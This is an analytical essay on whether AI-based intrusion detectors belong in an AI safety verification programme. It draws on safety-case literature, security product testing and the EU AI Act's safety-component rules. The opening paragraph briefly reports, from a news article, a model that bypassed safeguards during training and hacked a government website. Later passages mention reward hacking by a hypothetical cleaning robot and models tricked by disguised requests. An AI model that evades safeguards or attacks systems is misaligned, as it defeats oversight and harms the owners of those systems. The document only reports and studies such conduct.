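In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of AI-driven attacks speculative, but it is much less so now. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an October 2026 news report, describes governments and companies shutting down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. It also mentions an OpenAI model that bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. An intrusion detector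 on that website would have been a safeguard against a misbehaving model. Better defence may still not lower the overall risk, partly because some security techniques also help attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly defensive techniques.

A programme that covered only the protection of AI systems would admit fairly few tools. It would include a detector guarding the servers that hold a leading developer's model, but not the water utility's detector, because the pump controllers contain no AI for an intruder to steal or hijack. If the programme also covered attacks that AI makes easier, it would have to admit the utility's detector along with nearly all antivirus research, since an attacker can use AI to help write almost any malware. Better passwords and a lock on the server room would reduce the same harm. Hendrycks and colleagues limit systemic safety research to work that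 applies ML, but for the practical reason that they expect most of their readers to be ML researchers. ARIA, which turned to cybersecurity for similar reasons, will fund software that contains no AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, because their definition of ML safety emphasises long-term and long-tail risks, and they focus on problems that more capable AI is likely to make harder. A detector for attacks that AI agents carry out too fast for people to follow would probably fit that description, but a slightly better scanner for familiar viruses would not. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention how little research there was on deep learning for cybersecurity, though that was a better reason in 2021 than it is now, when language-model agents already sift alerts for security teams.

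Even with these limits, the argument mainly supports building good detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues also count forecasting tools for political leaders as part of systemic safety, because leaders' bad decisions in a crisis can make a reliable technology dangerous. A verification programme could agree that such tools help AI safety and still decline to fund them, since its job is to check systems, not build them. It has a reason to verify a detector that people rely on to keep an AI system out of an intruder's hands, because those people need to know whether the detector works.

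### Safety cases that rest on security

*Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) begins with the safety of physical systems. Operators of railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system meets its safety requirements. Traditionally, the people who wrote these cases left security to others, often assuming that an "air gap" separated the equipment from outside networks. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the air gap is often a myth and that safety systems now use the same commodity hardware, software and network protocols as other systems.

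To show what follows, they took the skeleton of a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump and went through it claim by claim, asking what would change if somebody might attack the device. The hazards themselves did not change, but judgements of their likelihood might, because accidents were no longer the only cause to consider. Other claims needed more work:

- The original case said that an evaluator had tested a sample device and that the supply chain delivered an equivalent one. An attacker could alter the device on the way.
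- Safety standards already require developers to justify their trust in their software tools. Developers would now also have to consider whether somebody had rigged a tool to insert malicious code or hide what it found.
- The case said that the device would stay safe in future. Attackers improve, so existing protections weaken, and the owner may have to replace equipment sooner than planned.

By the end, a significant part of the safety case had to deal with security. This was a worked illustration, so it doesn't show how often insecure equipment hurts people. The reasoning is hard to fault, though, because a safety case that assumes nobody will tamper with the system is worth little if somebody can. Britain's National Protective Security Authority repeats the subtitle as official guidance in *Security-informed safety*. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, which gives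 guidance for autonomous systems, applies the idea to a vehicle with learned components. An attacker who feeds the vehicle false data could make it brake in the middle of a traffic junction.

The original safety case included a claim that the operator would detect and respond to non-malicious events, such as a failed component. Bloomfield and colleagues add a matching claim for malicious events, which a detector can help support. Suppose the utility's safety case includes the claim that no intruder can keep a pump at a dangerous pressure for more than two minutes, and the evidence is that the detector will raise an alarm and an operator will step in. The safety case then depends on the share of attacks that the detector misses. A detector qualifies in this way only if the plant could hurt people, its safety case depends on stopping attacks, and the operator relies on the detector to stop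 them.

Most antivirus research would not qualify, because no safety case depends on the virus scanner on an accountant's laptop. The utility's detector would not qualify either if each pump had a mechanical relief valve that kept the pressure safe whatever command the pump received. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a structured case lets engineers sort issues into those that concern only safety, only security, or both. This is a good answer to the fear that security will absorb safety. An engineer can remove the detector from the case and check whether the main claim still holds.

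But the same safety case also depends on staff training, honest suppliers and control over who can change the settings, none of which has anything to do with AI. The slogan that an insecure system can't be safe implies that security is necessary for safety, but not that all security research is safety research, let alone AI safety research. A supporter could reply that an AI safety programme need only take on the parts of a safety case that rest on learned components, because engineers' usual methods handle those parts worst. That is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about learned components that Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in 2013, did not make.

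### Average traffic and worst traffic

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI itself in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Their main example is a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests. The model may refuse plainly worded requests but comply when a determined attacker disguises them. The training reduces accidental harm, but somebody also has to protect the model against attack, so security is often a precondition for safety.

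They describe a mathematical difference between the two kinds of work. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *L* for the loss, a number that measures how bad its output is. Safety researchers typically try to make the average loss small over inputs *x* from some fairly stable source *D*:

min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

Security researchers try to make the worst loss small over the set *A* of inputs that an attacker could choose:

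min over *θ* of max *L*(*θ*, *a*), with *a* in *A*.

For the utility's detector, *D* is the network's usual traffic and *A* is whatever the threat model allows an intruder to send. Improving one quantity can worsen the other. Qi and colleagues cite research showing that common ways of hardening a model against attack reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

This conflict is perhaps the best reason for a single programme to look at both. Suppose that hardening the utility's detector cuts the share of disguised attacks it misses from 30% to 10%, but raises the false positive rate from one in 100,000 sessions to three. If the network carries 100,000 harmless sessions a day, version (c) would cut off healthy pump controllers about three times a day instead of once. Reviewers who looked only at attacks would prefer the hardened detector and those who looked only at accidents would prefer the old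 one, but neither group would be weighing one harm against the other.

Qi and colleagues also offer some evidence that people neglect security when a document or rule mentions only safety. The technical report for one well-known language model contains the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. Word counts are crude evidence, and the history of medical devices is more convincing. US manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to explicitly consider cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law requiring it in 2022.

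Still, Qi and colleagues offer only limited support for including detectors in an AI safety programme. They warn that people who conflate safety and security may neglect one of them. They want risk managers to cover both, but two separate programmes could do that if they cooperated. They illustrate the distinction with NSF's exclusion of adversaries and a US defence programme that funded research on protecting AI from deception. They also use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems. Their paper is therefore a good reason to include attacks in the tests once a programme has decided to verify a detector, but a much weaker reason to admit the detector in the first place.

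### Learned systems whose errors are costly

An argument from analogy could supply that reason. Hendrycks and colleagues provide most of its premises, though they do not present it separately. They note that people use ML in hospitals, on roads and in military command centres, where unsafe systems could kill people. ML systems also differ from ordinary software because people can't easily read their learned weights, developers test them on particular cases, and a few short patches can't make them error-free. They conclude that established software safety methods will not be enough.

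All of this applies equally to a neural network that analyses network traffic and one that analyses X-rays. If a programme exists to verify learned systems whose errors can cause serious harm, and a detector is such a system, then there should be a reason to leave it out. Belonging to a different department is a weak reason, because it doesn't affect how the neural network fails.

Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda also cites intrusion and malware detection as examples of systems that fail when adversaries change their behaviour. It includes both in a short list of real-world settings where researchers should develop better anomaly detectors. The paper compares operating powerful AI to running nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where operators need a detector that misses little and seldom raises false alarms, because people who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. Such a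 detector could also watch for malicious use of an AI system and trigger a fail-safe. On this view, an intrusion detector is closely related to a safety monitor for a powerful AI system.

It is hard to decide what counts as costly. A missed phishing email can lose a company millions of pounds, and so can a poor model of credit risk. If financial loss is enough, the programme would have to admit all antivirus research, fraud detection and much of banking. Hendrycks and colleagues could not easily exclude financial loss, because one of their own examples is the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock market value.

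A supporter can reply that the argument covers only verification. Most antivirus research tries to catch more malware, and a rule like NSF's on accuracy would exclude many such proposals. But a team that produced a rigorous bound on the false positive rate of an office spam filter would still qualify, and funding that work seems a poor use of an AI safety budget. The programme could exclude it by setting a minimum level of harm, such as injury or the loss of an essential service. The argument from likeness would then show only that a detector should meet the same minimum as any other learned system. This modest conclusion is hard to deny, and it is enough to rule out a blanket exclusion of security tools.

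The arguments from dependence and likeness work better together. Dependence explains why a detector can matter to safety, but a programme that used this argument alone would also admit staff training. If it used only likeness, which explains why learned components need special methods, it would also admit spam filters. A programme that required both that a safety case rely on the tool and that the tool have a learned component could admit the utility's detector and exclude the spam filter, the training course and an ordinary firewall. It would also exclude the detector guarding an AI developer's servers, unless the developer had written a safety case that relied on it.

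### The UK and US institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Supporters of inclusion might point to this and to other governments that have dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, but Britain's change did not amount to a decision that malware scanners are a matter for AI safety. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, uses "security" mainly to mean national security and crime. It lists the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

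In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with through other schemes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this possibility.

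The institute has since done practical work on cyber defence, which is a better precedent than its name. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes a pilot the institute ran with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's cyber coordination centre. Teams used leading AI models to search public government code for weaknesses and produced 407 findings, some of which could have let an attacker bypass a login or run code on a government system. Departments checked the findings and fixed all the critical ones. By October 2026, two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and the government planned to extend the work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*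 describes how the institute has also used AI models to look for faulty settings on its own research platform.

This is AI for security, and a body founded to work on AI safety helped to do it. But the code-search teams used general-purpose models to find flaws, and people checked the results before anyone acted on them. Verifying a detector that judges live traffic is a different task. The Cabinet Office also promises to support "AI verification", but it means checking claims about how developers built, tested and assessed AI systems.

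On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI's tasks include writing guidelines for securing AI systems, making voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in AI systems from rival countries. These tasks cover the security of AI and how AI might help attackers, but not the verification of defensive products.

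CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often gave it models with some safeguards removed so that it could measure dangerous abilities. But its influence seems limited. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (mid-2026) puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost six times as much. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In October 2026, Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration for AI safety standards, independent testing and more use of defensive AI, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Their letter puts defensive AI on the same agenda as AI safety but leaves open whether the same people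 should work on both.

Critics thought both governments had narrowed the meaning of safety. Soon after the British change, experts warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* that a security framing could leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the US change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, however, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

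The critics are right about bias, which the British government openly removed from the AI Security Institute's remit. The argument that Britain gave up on the safety of AI models themselves is weaker, because in February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million scheme for alignment research. The complaint about priorities is stronger in the US, because CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

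## The case for leaving them out

A funder can believe that intrusion detectors matter and that some fail dangerously, and still want someone other than an AI safety programme to verify them. The reasons concern the meaning of "safety", the blame for a missed attack, the testing that security products already get, and the size of research budgets. Each reason supports some exclusion, but not of the whole product category.

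### Accidents as the subject of AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) limits its subject to accidents, in which a system designed for some task produces harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess to earn its reward for a tidy room. The robot might also experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or use cleaning methods learned in a factory that are dangerous in an office. None of these cases involves an attacker. Security appears near the end of the paper, in a list of related problems that also includes privacy, fairness and the abuse of machine learning to harm people. The security entry covers what an adversary can do to a learned system, and no entry covers the use of learned systems to keep adversaries out.

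The 2016 list shows how several leading researchers set the scope of AI safety, but they were choosing topics for a paper. They strongly supported work on security and said that the related problems overlapped with accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave safety a wider scope that included cyber threats made worse by AI, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts with the 2016 list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that the categories miss.

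Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a better argument from definition. Safety work prevents a system from harming its surroundings, while security work protects the system from outside threats, often attackers. Methods designed for one may therefore work poorly for the other. Common security scoring schemes, for example, rate how severe a software vulnerability is and how likely someone is to exploit it, but not the harm a model does when it works as designed. Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about the term "red teaming". In security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which is closer to what engineers call stress testing.

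Separate terms also help people who write and enforce rules. *For Policy's Sake*, by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, finds that regulators often group safety and security together, which leads to misplaced requirements. Policy teams need to know who is accountable for what. Lin and colleagues add that safety rules tend to emphasise testing before release, while security rules call for cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. At the water utility, if the detector cuts off a healthy pump controller, somebody has to retrain the model or raise its threshold. If an intruder has stolen an operator's password, somebody, probably a different person, has to change it and find out what else the intruder touched.

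But these distinctions classify problems rather than products, and one product can have both kinds of problem. By Khlaaf's test, a detector that wrongly cuts off a pump has a safety problem, because the system is harming its surroundings. If an intruder steals the detector's model, the same product has a security problem. Khlaaf also rejects defining safety as accident prevention and treats a threat as a possible type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model. Lin and colleagues define safety and security as properties of an AI system, and a detector can have or lack either.

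A programme can still use these definitions to leave model theft, poisoned training data and evasion to security researchers, much as NSF did. It would then have no principled reason to reject a study of wrongful cut-offs, or of attacks that the detector misses because the utility has bought new controllers.

### No worse than no detector

One argument for leaving out AI-based security tools is that AI safety is about harm that AI systems add to the world, and a detector that misses an attack adds none. If an intruder stops the utility's pumps and the detector misses the attack, the intruder caused the harm, and the pumps would have stopped without the detector too. By contrast, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car would have been unhurt without the car.

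The argument doesn't apply to false alarms. When version (c) cuts off a controller because of a storm, the detector causes a problem the pump would not otherwise have had. The same is true when version (b) blocks a legitimate command. So the argument covers at most half of what can go wrong with a detector that acts on its own output.

Product testers use the same comparison for missed attacks. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is an industry body that writes guidance for people who test security products. The June draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which covers products that protect AI agents, says a test case should normally count only if the harm happens when the product is absent or switched off. That is a sensible way to measure how much good a product does, but a poor way to decide whether its failures are a safety matter,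 because by that standard no protective device could ever have a safety failure. Smoke alarms don't start fires and relief valves don't raise the pressure in pipes, yet safety engineers still rate protective functions by what Khlaaf calls the probability of failure on demand, meaning how often the function fails when somebody needs it, as a security tool does when it misses an attack.

Supporters of exclusion can argue that AI-based detectors belong to network security, just as smoke alarms belong to fire safety, and that their use of machine learning is incidental. This is a fair point, and answering it requires showing that the detector itself can leave people worse off when it misses a threat.

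An AI-based attack detector can increase the number of successful attacks if people rely on it too much. Say a utility faces ten attempted break-ins a year. Before it bought a detector, its staff reviewed the logs by hand and caught seven of the attempts, so three succeeded. The detector misses four in ten. If the staff keep reviewing the logs, and the two methods miss attacks independently, about one attempt a year succeeds. If they stop because they trust the detector, four succeed, one more than before the utility bought it.

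More generally, let *s* be the share of attacks that got past the old precautions, *s′* the share that gets past whatever precautions remain, and β the share that the detector misses. With the same number of attempts and independent misses, the detector makes things worse when

β*s′* > *s*.

If nobody drops any of the old precautions, *s′* equals *s* and the detector can only help. If the detector replaces them all, *s′* is 1, and it does harm whenever it misses more than they did. A miss rate of 40% is plausible, since every common agent design that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed at least that share of attack alerts. Even a good detector can do harm if it makes managers feel safe enough to connect the pumping stations to the internet. Attempts might then rise from ten a year to 40, and a detector that misses only 10% of them, with no other precautions, would again let four through.

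The comparison with "no detector" is therefore ambiguous. Amodei and colleagues met the same difficulty when they considered penalising an AI agent for its side effects, measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Likewise, switching off the detector after three years would not bring back the staff who used to read the logs. Amodei and colleagues also warn that safety checks based on learned models can fail silently when real data differ from the training data, in which case the utility would get no signal to restart the reviews.

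This reply is weakest in its evidence that people do drop precautions. The security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried that everyone would trust the model and miss an attack, but their worry doesn't show that behaviour changed. Amodei and colleagues also observe that systems that only make recommendations have relatively limited potential to cause harm compared with systems that directly control things. That favours leaving out version (a), which can only alert staff, although staff who trust it will treat the absence of an alert as advice to do nothing.

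A programme could reasonably exclude a detector that only raises alarms and has not replaced other precautions. It could ask each applicant to list any precautions users have relaxed since buying the tool and any new connections they have made to outside networks. If the list is empty, an attack that such a detector misses leaves the public no worse off than they would be without it.

### What existing testers check

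Security products have had independent testers for much longer than most AI systems. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) has published guidance since 2008, including a guide to false-positive testing in 2010. It adopted guidelines on AI agents in September 2026, according to its *Documents*. An AI safety programme that verified malware scanners might repeat work that vendors and customers already pay for.

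*Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), from the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, reports on 16 products. The best stopped 99.8% of 400 attacks, missing about one. If future attacks resemble the tested ones, its true miss rate could still be as high as just over 1%, at 95% confidence. To win approval, a product had to score at least 90% in each of two protection tests, with no false alarms on common business software and fewer than 50 on other clean software or websites. Fifteen of the 16 passed.

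These are good tests for an office computer, but a command to a pump is neither a program nor a website. The same laboratory came closer with a test whose results it announced in May (AV-Comparatives, 2026). It simulated a 14-stage attack and ran separate scenarios of harmless administrative work to see how many false alarms each product raised. The testers turned off blocking so that they could observe detection alone, which suits their purpose but means the test cannot show how often a product would wrongly cut off a healthy machine. The laboratory named only the nine products it certified, not those that fell short.

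MITRE, a US non-profit, tests security products by imitating particular groups of attackers and recording which of their steps each product notices or blocks. In its latest enterprise round, MITRE (2025) tested 11 vendors' products against methods used by a criminal group and a Chinese espionage group. It does not rank the products. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, an article in a German trade magazine, calls this an open-book test. MITRE names the attackers months ahead, and vendors tune their products for them. Vendors may also change settings during the test, though MITRE marks the results that follow. A good result may therefore show only that a vendor can set up its product to catch an attack it already knows about.

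MITRE has also looked at false alarms. It reports that, after the 2024 round, the manager of the evaluations said some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. In the next round, three products blocked harmless activity during one test, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE dropped another test, in which an attacker tampered with the system that confirms users' identities, because it was hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration. The utility's detector has the same problem when an intruder sends a well-formed command from an operator's account.

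Formal certification requires less than its name suggests. Common Criteria is an international standard under which licensed laboratories evaluate the security of computer products. NIAP runs the scheme in the United States. Its *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026) covers software that watches an organisation's computers for signs of an attack and helps staff respond. The product must produce alerts with a severity and a timeline, record what users do, encrypt connections, support 64-character passwords, and be able to quarantine a computer or a file. The mandatory requirements don't include a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate. The threats listed are stolen credentials and misuse of the product's settings, so the module is mostly about protecting the detector.

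The laboratory instructions for the previous version show that the result may depend little on how well a product detects attacks. Under NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)* (2020), evaluators tested the detection of anomalous activity by running three fixed tests on Windows and two on Linux and checking whether alerts appeared. One of the Linux tests only copied a file from another computer, which administrators do all the time. A product that raised an alert at every such copy would have passed that test, and five handwritten rules could have passed all five tests without a learned model.

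A working group has drafted AI-specific additions to Common Criteria, according to ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the entry for a planned standard. ICCC's *Everything AI and Common Criteria*, a 2026 conference panel, also acknowledges that current methods might not fully capture the security of AI systems.

Most of these testers treat the product as a black box. AMTSO recommends judging the value it adds for the user, whatever technology the vendor uses. This is fair to vendors, and a bad model will score as badly as a bad set of rules. But some failures of learned systems show up only over time or in a particular place. The testers use their own test environments, so they can't tell how a detector trained on one utility's traffic will perform after that utility replaces its controllers. AMTSO recognises part of the problem in its draft. It asks testers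 to repeat runs when results vary, and to disclose if they wiped the product's memory between stages, because that would mean they hadn't tested what it had learned.

These gaps don't by themselves mean that an AI safety programme should fill them. A test laboratory could probably add a change of equipment to its routine more cheaply than a funder could set up a new project. However, vendors take part voluntarily and can leave. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of MITRE's 2025 round. They said they wanted to concentrate on their products. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that his team might have made the test too hard. Vendors have not given up on testing, though. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault,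 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a scheme run by SE Labs. But a tester that depends on willing vendors has little reason to develop a test that most of them would fail.

Testing laboratories already supply detection rates, product comparisons and certificates, which is a good reason not to spend safety money on producing more of them. That reason doesn't apply to a new method for measuring errors that the laboratories don't measure.

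### A scope that can still turn things down

Nearly every useful AI system protects somebody from something. Fraud detectors protect savings, flood forecasts protect houses, and spam filters protect inboxes. If protection were enough to qualify, a reviewer would have no basis for choosing between a spam filter and a surgical robot. NSF's $20 million would have paid for only 25 of its smaller projects at the full price. In a programme of that size, each intrusion detector takes the place of another system, possibly one that has no commercial testers. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that research can become diluted, and say that clear terms help funders allocate money.

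AMTSO has applied the same reasoning to its own work. Its draft guidelines leave out the alignment of AI models and don't attempt to solve every problem in AI safety, because the first version is meant to be practical and limited. That is sensible for a group of malware testers. But if safety funders exclude security products while security testers exclude AI safety, a wrongful cut-off at a pumping station may fall outside both groups' work. *For Policy's Sake* accepts that rigid distinctions could reinforce such silos.

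Product labels are also easy to change. An anomaly detector trained on the utility's normal traffic may flag a failing controller as well as an intruder. Amodei and colleagues list anomaly detection as relevant to distribution shift, one of their five safety problems. If a programme bans security tools, an applicant can call the same detector a fault monitor and reapply. The ban would also exclude a detector that can shut down a town's pumps while admitting a learned controller for garden sprinklers.

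Still, a rule about categories has one advantage, which is that a reviewer can apply it after reading the first page. NSF's exclusion of work on adversaries was such a rule, and so is the EU AI Act's exception for cybersecurity components. Working out what harm a detector might do takes time and some knowledge of the equipment involved, such as pumps. A programme can keep most of the advantage by rejecting AI-based security tools unless the applicant names a serious harm that comes from the tool's own actions or from people's reliance on it, and explains why existing tests would not reveal the error behind it. Most proposals for better malware scanners would fail at once. A proposal to limit wrongful cut-offs by version (c) would get a full review, and would then have to compete with the proposal on the surgical robot.

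## The case for deciding by what the tool can do, and how EU law applies it

On the third position, a tool belongs in a safety verification programme if something it does, or fails to do, can endanger people or property, whether or not it is labelled a security tool. Version (c) of the water utility's detector, which can cut a pump controller off from the network, qualifies if losing control of the pump could burst a main. Version (a), which only alerts staff, qualifies only if the utility relies on those alerts to keep people safe. Both versions contain the same model, so a reviewer could not tell from the model alone which of them belongs in the programme.

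Safety engineers have sorted protective equipment this way for decades, and the EU has put a version of the test into its AI Act. But EU lawmakers also made an exception for cybersecurity, which sometimes conflicts with the test when both are applied to the same product.

### How safety engineers decide

Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, engineers start with the hazards of a piece of equipment and work out which functions must operate to keep the risk tolerable. These are safety functions, regardless of whether a valve, a relay or a computer performs them, or which department paid for them.

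Engineers then work out how reliable each function has to be. If a dangerous situation arises *D* times a year and the utility can tolerate harm *T* times a year, its protection may fail in at most *T*/*D* of those situations. For example, if intruders would send the pumps a dangerous command once every ten years, and the utility can tolerate a dangerous pressure surge once every 1,000 years, version (c) may miss at most one such command in 100 when it is the only protection. If each pump also has a relief valve that fails one time in 50, independently of the detector, the detector may miss up to half of the commands.

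The lowest safety integrity level in the standard begins at a tenfold reduction in risk. A detector that only has to halve the risk falls below that level, and engineers would not normally count it as a safety function.

This arithmetic treats attacks like random breakdowns, but an intruder may choose the commands that the detector misses. IEC 61508 therefore calls for a security analysis where deliberate interference is reasonably foreseeable, and refers engineers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, a security measure must not impair a plant's essential functions, which include protecting health, safety and the environment, unless a risk assessment supports the impairment. So specialists in industrial security also judge a security tool partly by what it can do to the plant. Before installing version (c), the utility would have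 to work out whether operators could keep a pump safe if they couldn't reach it over the network.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, adds a scale for how close an AI system is to a safety function. Level A is for AI that forms part of a safety-related system, with a separate grade for AI that makes decisions there automatically. Level B is for AI used only during development. Level C is for AI that has no safety function but can still affect one, and level D is for AI that engineers have separated from safety functions well enough that it cannot affect them. Version (a) could be at level D if it receives only copies of the traffic. Version (c) is at least at level C because it can cut operators off from a controller.

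*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the US National Academies, similarly covers systems whose failure can cause serious harm. Much of the difficulty in assessing them is that machine learning researchers usually report average performance, while safety engineers need evidence about rare failures.

The main drawback of the function test is that its result depends on where the tool is installed. The same detector may be critical at one utility and unimportant at another that has relief valves. A vendor can't know which case applies when it puts the product on sale, and a reviewer can't know without drawings of the plant. EU lawmakers dealt with this problem by giving a large role to the purpose the vendor intends for the product.

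### The AI Act's safety components

The AI Act allows companies to sell "high-risk" AI systems, but the providers, meaning the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own names, must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by other EU safety laws, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or because its use is on a list in the Act, which includes critical infrastructure such as water supply. In both cases, a detector's classification depends mainly on whether it is a "safety component".

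The Act sets two tests for this, and a component needs to meet only one. It meets the purpose test if it fulfils a safety function for a product or an AI system. It meets the failure test if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property.

Lawmakers amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026 because they thought it was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the purpose test by specifying that a component has a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A new paragraph excludes AI systems that serve only non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, efficiency or quality control. Under the next paragraph, however, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as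 a safety component.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains both tests most fully. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*. The draft predates the amendment, but its account of a safety function is almost the same as the one lawmakers adopted. In early September the Commission still called the guidelines a draft on its guidance pages.

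In one example the Commission uses to illustrate the failure test, an AI system makes combustion in a gas appliance more efficient. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. An AI system that only schedules the heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a malfunction is a cold house or a larger bill.

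The Commission counts false positives, false negatives and gradual drift in performance as failures. A theoretical possibility of danger is not enough. A failure endangers people if, for example, it leaves a product in an unsafe state or prevents a protective response. Purely financial loss, damage to reputation and minor loss of service do not count.

On this reading, a missed attack can count as a dangerous failure even though an intruder caused the harm, contrary to the argument that a detector adds no harm by missing an attack. The failure test also excludes an office spam filter, because its mistakes normally cost only money.

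### The exception for cybersecurity

For critical infrastructure, lawmakers made an exception to these tests in a recital, one of the numbered explanations printed before the articles of an EU law. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, as given by ai-act-law.eu, defines safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but are not needed for it to run. Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. The recital excludes components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes".

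The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the part of the draft about listed uses, adds limits. An AI system in the water supply is high-risk only if its intended user is an operator that a member state has formally designated as critical. The system must itself perform a safety function, and assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The Commission also excludes components designed only to prevent damage by third parties.

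The closest example to the utility's detector is an AI system for an electricity grid that monitors network traffic for anomalous patterns and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The Commission considers it outside the high-risk category because its only purpose is cybersecurity, and notes that it runs independently of the systems that control the grid. Apart from the industry, the system is the same as version (a).

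Other examples are harder to reconcile:

- Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of an electricity site are high-risk, because they directly protect the infrastructure. Yet the people they guard against are third parties, just as network intruders are.
- A honeypot, a decoy system that lures attackers, is not high-risk even when its purpose is to neutralise threats in real time. Being able to act is therefore not enough to make a security tool a safety component.
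- An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, although a sensor only detects. A patrol robot in a heating plant is not, and the Commission's reason is that it can only detect.
- An AI system that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk. One that finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not.

In the perimeter example, a burglar who climbs the fence and an intruder who steals a password may both want to stop the same pump. The law classes the AI camera that should catch the burglar as a safety component and the AI detector that should catch the intruder as a cybersecurity component, although the likely consequences for the town are the same if either fails. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid regulating security products twice, which would be a reasonable motive but is unrelated to how dangerous a failure would be.

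The exception also has a weak legal basis for tools that can do damage, because it appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot override an article. Lawmakers have now written into an article that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", without repeating the cybersecurity exception there. A critic of the exception could therefore argue that a detector is a safety component if it can endanger people by cutting off a pump.

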